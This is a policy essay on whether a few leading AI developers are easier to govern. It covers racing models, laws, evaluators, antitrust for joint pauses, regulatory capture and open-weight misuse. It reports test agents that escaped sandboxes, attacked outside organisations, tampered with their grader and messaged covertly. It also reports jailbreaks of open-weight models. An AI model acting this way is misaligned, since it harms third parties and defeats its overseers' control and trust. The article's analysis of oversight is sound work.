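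Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise regards training compute as a useful first screen, and looks for ways to govern inference too. He finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference already have some commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings assume that large commercial providers handle the inference, so concentration helps a regulator here too, but it is concentration among the companies that run models rather than those that train them.

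### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the worry that rivals will neglect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A larger μ means that capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

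A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s and have a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

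s = μ/(en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team with many rivals has less to lose from cutting safety, because it probably wasn't going to win.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 0.5:

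| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (high μ). Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Enmity (e) always raises the risk. With μ = 1 and no information, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster at e = 1 and none at e = 0.5.

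In the model, danger is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, so reporting rules that help officials could increase it if rivals also learn how close they are to one another. Confidential reporting would reduce this risk, although developers already learn a good deal about their rivals from public benchmarks. Later modelling makes the effect of information less certain. Sastry and colleagues cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) on "knife-edge results" to support their view that the value of sharing information depends heavily on context.

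The model is also very simple. It has one race and one winner, whereas the lead in frontier AI has changed hands repeatedly. It has no regulator, and precautions never help a team win. One commenter in an online discussion of the model, *ai arms race*, objected that AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. Forethought makes a broader case for "races to the top", in which rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

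If customers' preference for safe products halved the competitive advantage of cutting safety, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling μ. With no information, e = 1 and an original μ of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero for two teams, but only from 80% to 60% for five. Rewards for safety can therefore make racing much less dangerous without removing the advantage of having fewer teams.

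Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a merger can change enmity as well as the number of teams. In the case without information, five companies with enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 1 face a 60% risk. If they merge into two national projects with complete enmity towards each other, the risk is still 50%. If the five companies had been slightly friendlier, with e = 0.4, their risk would already have been 50%, and the merger would not have reduced it.

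Forethought is similarly unsure how a single Western project would affect competition with China. The West might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, and be able to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the Western one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause. Teams within the Western project might still race one another.

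### Security

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it outside the developer's control, so regulating the developer is less useful if the developer's security is poor. Having fewer developers reduces the attack surface, meaning the points at which an intruder could get in. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of losing its best model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 23%. If the five merged and the combined developer had the same 5% chance, the overall risk would fall to 5%. It might fall further, because the merged developer would have more money for security than any of the five had and probably more help from government agencies.

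But the merged developer would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects that it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. In the example, the merger would still make theft less likely unless the new developer's chance of having its model stolen rose above 23%. However, a theft could do more harm if pooling chips and staff had put that model far ahead of any other.

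The attack surface may shrink less than the number of developers does. Fewer developers have fewer separate security systems, but Forethought points out that other weak points, such as employees and buildings, grow with a project's total size. A single project could have a larger attack surface than several smaller ones if it grew much bigger than all of them together. A government could also get some of the security benefit without merging developers, by setting strict security standards for every frontier developer or helping them meet those standards.

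Regulation also creates targets. Sastry and colleagues warn that information about chips, data centres and training methods could leak once developers report it to officials, and that storing those records centrally would attract attackers. A regulator that oversees only a few developers may hold detailed records on all the most capable models in one place.

The value of stolen model weights depends on how soon comparable models become available and how much the stolen model costs to run. Open-weight models recently trailed the leading models by about six months, so a thief who could wait that long might have little reason to steal. Ord adds that if a model needs a lot of inference compute to perform well, the thief still has to pay for that compute, which at large scale could cost far more than training the model did. Stolen weights would then be most useful to a government or company that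 already had plenty of chips.

Forethought thinks that a single Western project would probably be harder to steal from, but that China would try harder to steal from it. It therefore expects merging Western projects to do more to keep dangerous models from less capable thieves than from China.

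## Have governments managed to govern the few leading developers?

Governments first had a real chance to test these arguments in 2025 and 2026. Legislators in the European Union and several American states passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, and the leading companies made voluntary promises. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often without anyone checking each step. The break-ins tested both parts of governability: whether officials could find out what had happened, and whether they could make the companies do anything about it.

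### Laws for the largest developers

Legislators can single out frontier developers by how much compute they use, how much they earn or how many customers they have.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
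| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

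Illinois SB 315 also singles out large developers. Most of the American duties concern transparency, and neither California nor New York requires an official to approve a model before its release. The fines differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the European maximum would be $600 million.

Compute thresholds are a rough way to identify the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was above both the European and Californian thresholds, GPT-4 was above only the European one, and DeepSeek V3 was below both. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index in August 2025, but the speculative estimate of its training compute is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it might not have counted as a frontier model there. California's law would still apply to OpenAI if another of its models passed the threshold.

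The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online services with many users. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI must meet the extra duties, such as removing illegal content, by the end of December or face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue. The threshold measures concentration in use, so the law would also apply to a popular chatbot built on another company's model.

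President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so he pursued the same aim through an executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can use one to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to have the government examine their frontier models before release.

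### The European Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission had little leverage before August 2026. In May, its spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Although European officials were dealing with only two companies, they still needed each company's consent to gain access.

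On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

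The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information at the end of August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This gives the governability claim some support. Officials were already in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, while dozens of other companies had missed a basic duty and stayed away from the talks. (The Commission hasn't named the developers it asked about safety, so the groups may overlap.)

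On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

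The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both of them that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not yet imposed any penalty. The largest break-in took place in July, so even proceedings opened in December would come five months later. At the recent median of about seven weeks between records, the frontier advances three times in five months.

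An exemption in the AI Act could also limit what the Commission can do. It covers some research and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as KultureGeek explains in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. If the exemption covers internal tests, the Commission may have no authority over a developer's most capable models until the developer releases them.

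### What companies and governments learned late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on hacking exercises when they got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that its staff worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July.

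At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April. Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had mistakenly given Claude a real internet connection instead of a simulated one. Claude got into the systems by fairly simple means, including guessing weak passwords.

OpenAI took much longer to notice a break-in in Australia. One of its agents got into a government health-data portal in June, but the company didn't discover this until August and didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, according to *Wanted*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that draws on press reports.

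Reporting deadlines don't help much with delays like these. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so in a case like the Australian one they would not have started until August. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

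Regulators can't always see what matters by watching the developers, though the argument that a few developers are easier to govern depends on it. Even a regulator with only OpenAI to watch would have had to account for about 1,200 agents in a single test, and OpenAI itself had lost track of them. Virkkunen likewise said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

### Outside evaluators, on terms the companies set

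After the break-ins, the leading companies promised outsiders more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and proposed embedded evaluators, independent specialists with roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither promise was legally binding. CNBC noted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the promises also didn't settle who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

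The right to publish was soon disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

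Anthropic later agreed fairly generous terms with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, but not to user data, legal matters or model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, and can ask for redactions only in a few predefined categories. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence is more doubtful. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

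OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developer. It can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

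A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

Evaluators also have too much to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people reading one message a minute, seven hours a day, would need about 28 working days to read the 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face incident. They could use AI to sift the messages, but then they would have to trust that AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR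 for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may also reveal little about how models behave outside the test settings.

The White House then gathered similar promises into a one-page accord, which Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, though its text allows that the measures could later become law.

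On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the companies still choose their own auditors, and the government can't fine them for missing a deadline.

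### Pausing alone and pausing together

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks. It also paused work on its next model, Astra. The company made these decisions itself, so they are better evidence of its caution than of anyone's ability to govern it.

A company can also take back a promise to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge that the company would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict this, since a developer with close rivals is more likely to lose the race if it is careful. California's law wouldn't have prevented the change. It requires a large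 developer to follow its published safety framework, but lets the developer rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A joint pause would remove much of the fear of losing to rivals and should be easier to arrange when fewer developers have to agree. But competition authorities worry most about agreements among the few leading companies in a market, because these can remove nearly all the competition at once.

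In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category. A joint pause is on its face an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

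The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to stop. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. It would be legally safer for each developer to contract separately with a shared auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove the companies had an agreement.

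Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that bidding against one another on price would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that counted on this would risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

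The law leaves room for some cooperation, though none of the following examples involved an agreement to slow down. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. In 2026 they and Google began sharing information about attempts to distill their models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

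American officials mostly agree that safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers with concerns to discuss them. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement reassuring companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. But that statement covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A company can ask the authorities for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security warns that the answer often takes months.

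A U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. It would exempt agreements that delay or limit AI development or release, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce certain serious risks. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

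The bill would inform officials of any joint pause but not let them order one, and the notices would stay secret from the public. It may also have a loophole, because the clause that rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets mentions only exchanges of information. A court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to catch a delay that did either. By September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

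Opponents suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint delay would let the leaders save money while customers kept paying for existing models. But it would also give the developers just behind them time to catch up, unless they had also agreed to stop.

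Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring with one another. But this solution requires a government willing to give the order.

### How companies can influence the governments that regulate them

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, since officials may favour an industry because they rely on its information, hope to work there or have come to share its outlook. Capture can be more likely when an industry has only a few companies. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would save an industry $100 million. With five equal companies, each would save $20 million, so any one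 of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. With fifty, each would save only $2 million, so none would pay for it alone.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, is probably the most systematic study of capture in AI policy. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned companies managing the information that officials receive, seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily. The study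 is a good guide to where to look for capture, but it can't show how often capture happens, because it records experts' opinions and doesn't trace how companies changed particular decisions.

Advocacy since then is well documented. *Wanted* cites a *Washington Post* count showing that AI companies and their allies had committed more than $185 million to the 2026 elections by March. Of the 20 candidates they supported in early primaries in Texas and North Carolina, 19 won or reached a run-off. This is weak evidence of the money's influence, since donors often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. The money also came from factions that disagreed about how much regulation there should be. *Wanted* also cites an analysis by the news site Sludge, which found that 106 members of Congress had reported household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, and that 44 of them sat on committees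 that deal with AI.

People also move between government and the companies. According to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI. Paul Christiano headed safety at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, until 2026. He still advises it and sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Such moves don't always make people friendlier to the industry. In lectures published with Wiblin in 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI systems will seize control and argued for slowing down.

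Agenda-setting is harder to measure, but a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force wrote that only four of its thirty members were focused on safety and that the others were there to talk about growth (*When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

A government may go easy on AI companies without any lobbying because it depends on them for economic growth and as suppliers. According to a figure Thompson cites, AI-related shares accounted for 75% of the S&P 500's returns between November 2022 and 2025. A president who wants a rising stock market therefore has reason not to interfere. Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly exercise authority through systems that private companies build, which leaves officials less able to act without them. A supplier can still lose a government's favour, as the Pentagon's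 dispute with Anthropic shows. Having only a few developers worsens the dependence on suppliers because governments have less choice, but the dependence on growth comes from the industry's size and would exist even with fifty developers.

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman sees the American railroads as a warning. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres for AI will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroad building took 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890. The railroads made long journeys much faster and opened new markets to farmers. They also made a few industrialists very rich, and businessmen formed trusts that charged monopoly prices and often bribed politicians to leave them alone. Reforms such as the secret ballot came decades later.

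The comparison makes it plausible that economic power will become political power, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Most of the spending in the AI estimate hasn't happened yet. The American government also backed the transcontinental railroads with loans and land grants from the start, while rich private companies are paying for most of the AI build-out. Railroad owners therefore had a more direct reason to buy politicians, although AI companies still want permits, contracts and light regulation.

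Capture is harder to prove than influence because it requires showing that officials would otherwise have decided differently. A captured government might choose to rely on self-policing, as the accord does, but that choice also fits Trump's long-standing opposition to regulation. And Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the administration's own competition officials objected when the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to slow down together.

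### Did small numbers produce oversight?

So far, having only a few leading developers has mainly made them easier for governments to reach. Trump could get six companies to sign a single page, and the European Commission could question in detail the two companies whose agents had escaped. But no government ordered OpenAI to pause its training or told either company to admit evaluators. The companies made those decisions themselves and negotiated the terms.

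The strongest legal powers don't depend on there being few developers either. The Commission has authority over foreign developers because they want to sell in Europe, and that would be true if there were fifty of them. It would probably have known even less about what fifty developers were doing and taken longer to question them, so having only a few saved it time and staff. In December its powers were only four months old, and it may still use them to force changes. On the evidence up to then, having few developers made oversight possible but wasn't enough to produce it, because a regulator also needs legal authority, a way to see inside the companies and the will to use both.

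## What becomes harder to govern when capable models spread?

A regulator can stop people misusing a closed model by going to the company that runs it. This mostly stops working once the company publishes the weights, which it can't recall. If someone finds a flaw in the safeguards, the company can release a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the flawed one. The company also doesn't know who is running the model or why, so it has no logs to give the police after an attack, and it can't cut off a dangerous user who no longer needs its service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that these losses of control are permanent.

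Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. Some models refuse little to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. But government testers, who don't compete with Z.ai, had similar experiences with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused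 a hacking task, AISI asked again until it complied.

Regulators still have some options. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from hosting companies, and a law could require those companies to check their customers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests such checks for cloud providers, as well as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The last two can work even if everyone has the model, because an attacker still needs the equipment and DNA. Preventing publication is harder, especially across borders. Z.ai is a Beijing company that went public in Hong Kong, according to CAISI, so neither the EU nor the US could simply have ordered it to keep GLM-5.2 closed.

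Society also gains a good deal from open-weight models in return for these losses. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to a supplier, and no supplier can alter the model or take it away. Researchers can study the weights directly, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. In 2024 Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued more broadly that openness lets more people look for bias and security flaws, and lets small companies adapt a finished model for much less than it would cost to train one. One of its examples was BLOOM, a 46-language model built by more than 1,000 researchers. People who defend computer systems can also use an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission.

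### How much harm a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what was already possible. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some crime, and 20 would succeed using search engines, textbooks and existing models. If 30 succeed after a developer publishes a new model, the marginal risk is 10 additional successful crimes.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors, centers on this idea. The paper found that most existing research was too weak to show how much open models added to the risk of misuse. It also called on researchers to consider how easily society could defend itself against any new risk.

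A weakness of this approach is that the baseline keeps moving. A developer can say that its model adds little risk beyond last month's open-weight release, and the developer of that release may have said the same about the one before. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of successful crimes by 10%, there will be 2.6 times as many crimes, though no single release looks serious. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the same baseline, such as the models available in a given year.

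### Evidence on hacking

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier by comparing it with older closed models on two kinds of test. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding weaknesses in websites, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those for technically minded beginners to those for experts with ten years' experience, and the lag was about the same at every level.

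The longer lag comes from a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 real weaknesses in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security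 Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was also more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified success on a harder set of tests.

One success in ten attempts is too small a sample to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Repeated attempts would be riskier against a well-run company than in the test, though, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

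These comparisons may understate the importance of open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but most criminals can't do that. Without Kimi K3, they would have to use a closed model that may refuse their requests, on a service that may close their accounts. Kimi K3 could therefore add a lot to what they can do, even though it is well behind the frontier.

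Price may matter too. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs, at advertised prices, about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

These tests measured capability, but the marginal risk also depends on how many people attempt attacks, what they would otherwise have used and how quickly defenders respond, none of which the tests measured.

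### Evidence on biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

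Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that staff recorded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

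So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

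The participants used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the models resembled open-weight models in that respect. With a lag of about six months, open-weight models would have reached a similar general level by early 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much an open-weight model from early 2026 could help a beginner, but a poor guide to GLM-5.3 or its successors.

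The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That is compatible with the trial's weak result, because the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and an expert is more likely than a beginner to notice such mistakes.

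### Buying time

Even if every frontier developer kept its weights secret, dangerous capabilities would eventually spread, because technical improvements keep lowering the cost of matching an older model. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also help the biggest spenders stay ahead, which they call the performance effect.

The access effect can be very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. If both rates applied to a frontier model, its training cost would halve about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later and $600,000 after four. But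 if the original developer spent another $100 million after two years, it would get a model that would have cost about $1.3 billion at the start.

Overseeing the largest developers would therefore address the worst risks "at least for a time", as Pilz and colleagues put it. They call the time between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to malicious people the critical period. In this period, the leading developers can use their better models, and more copies of them, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have models good enough to exploit them. This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a slightly weaker model.

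Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer." In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use it to make society more resilient instead of trying to stop the capability from ever spreading.

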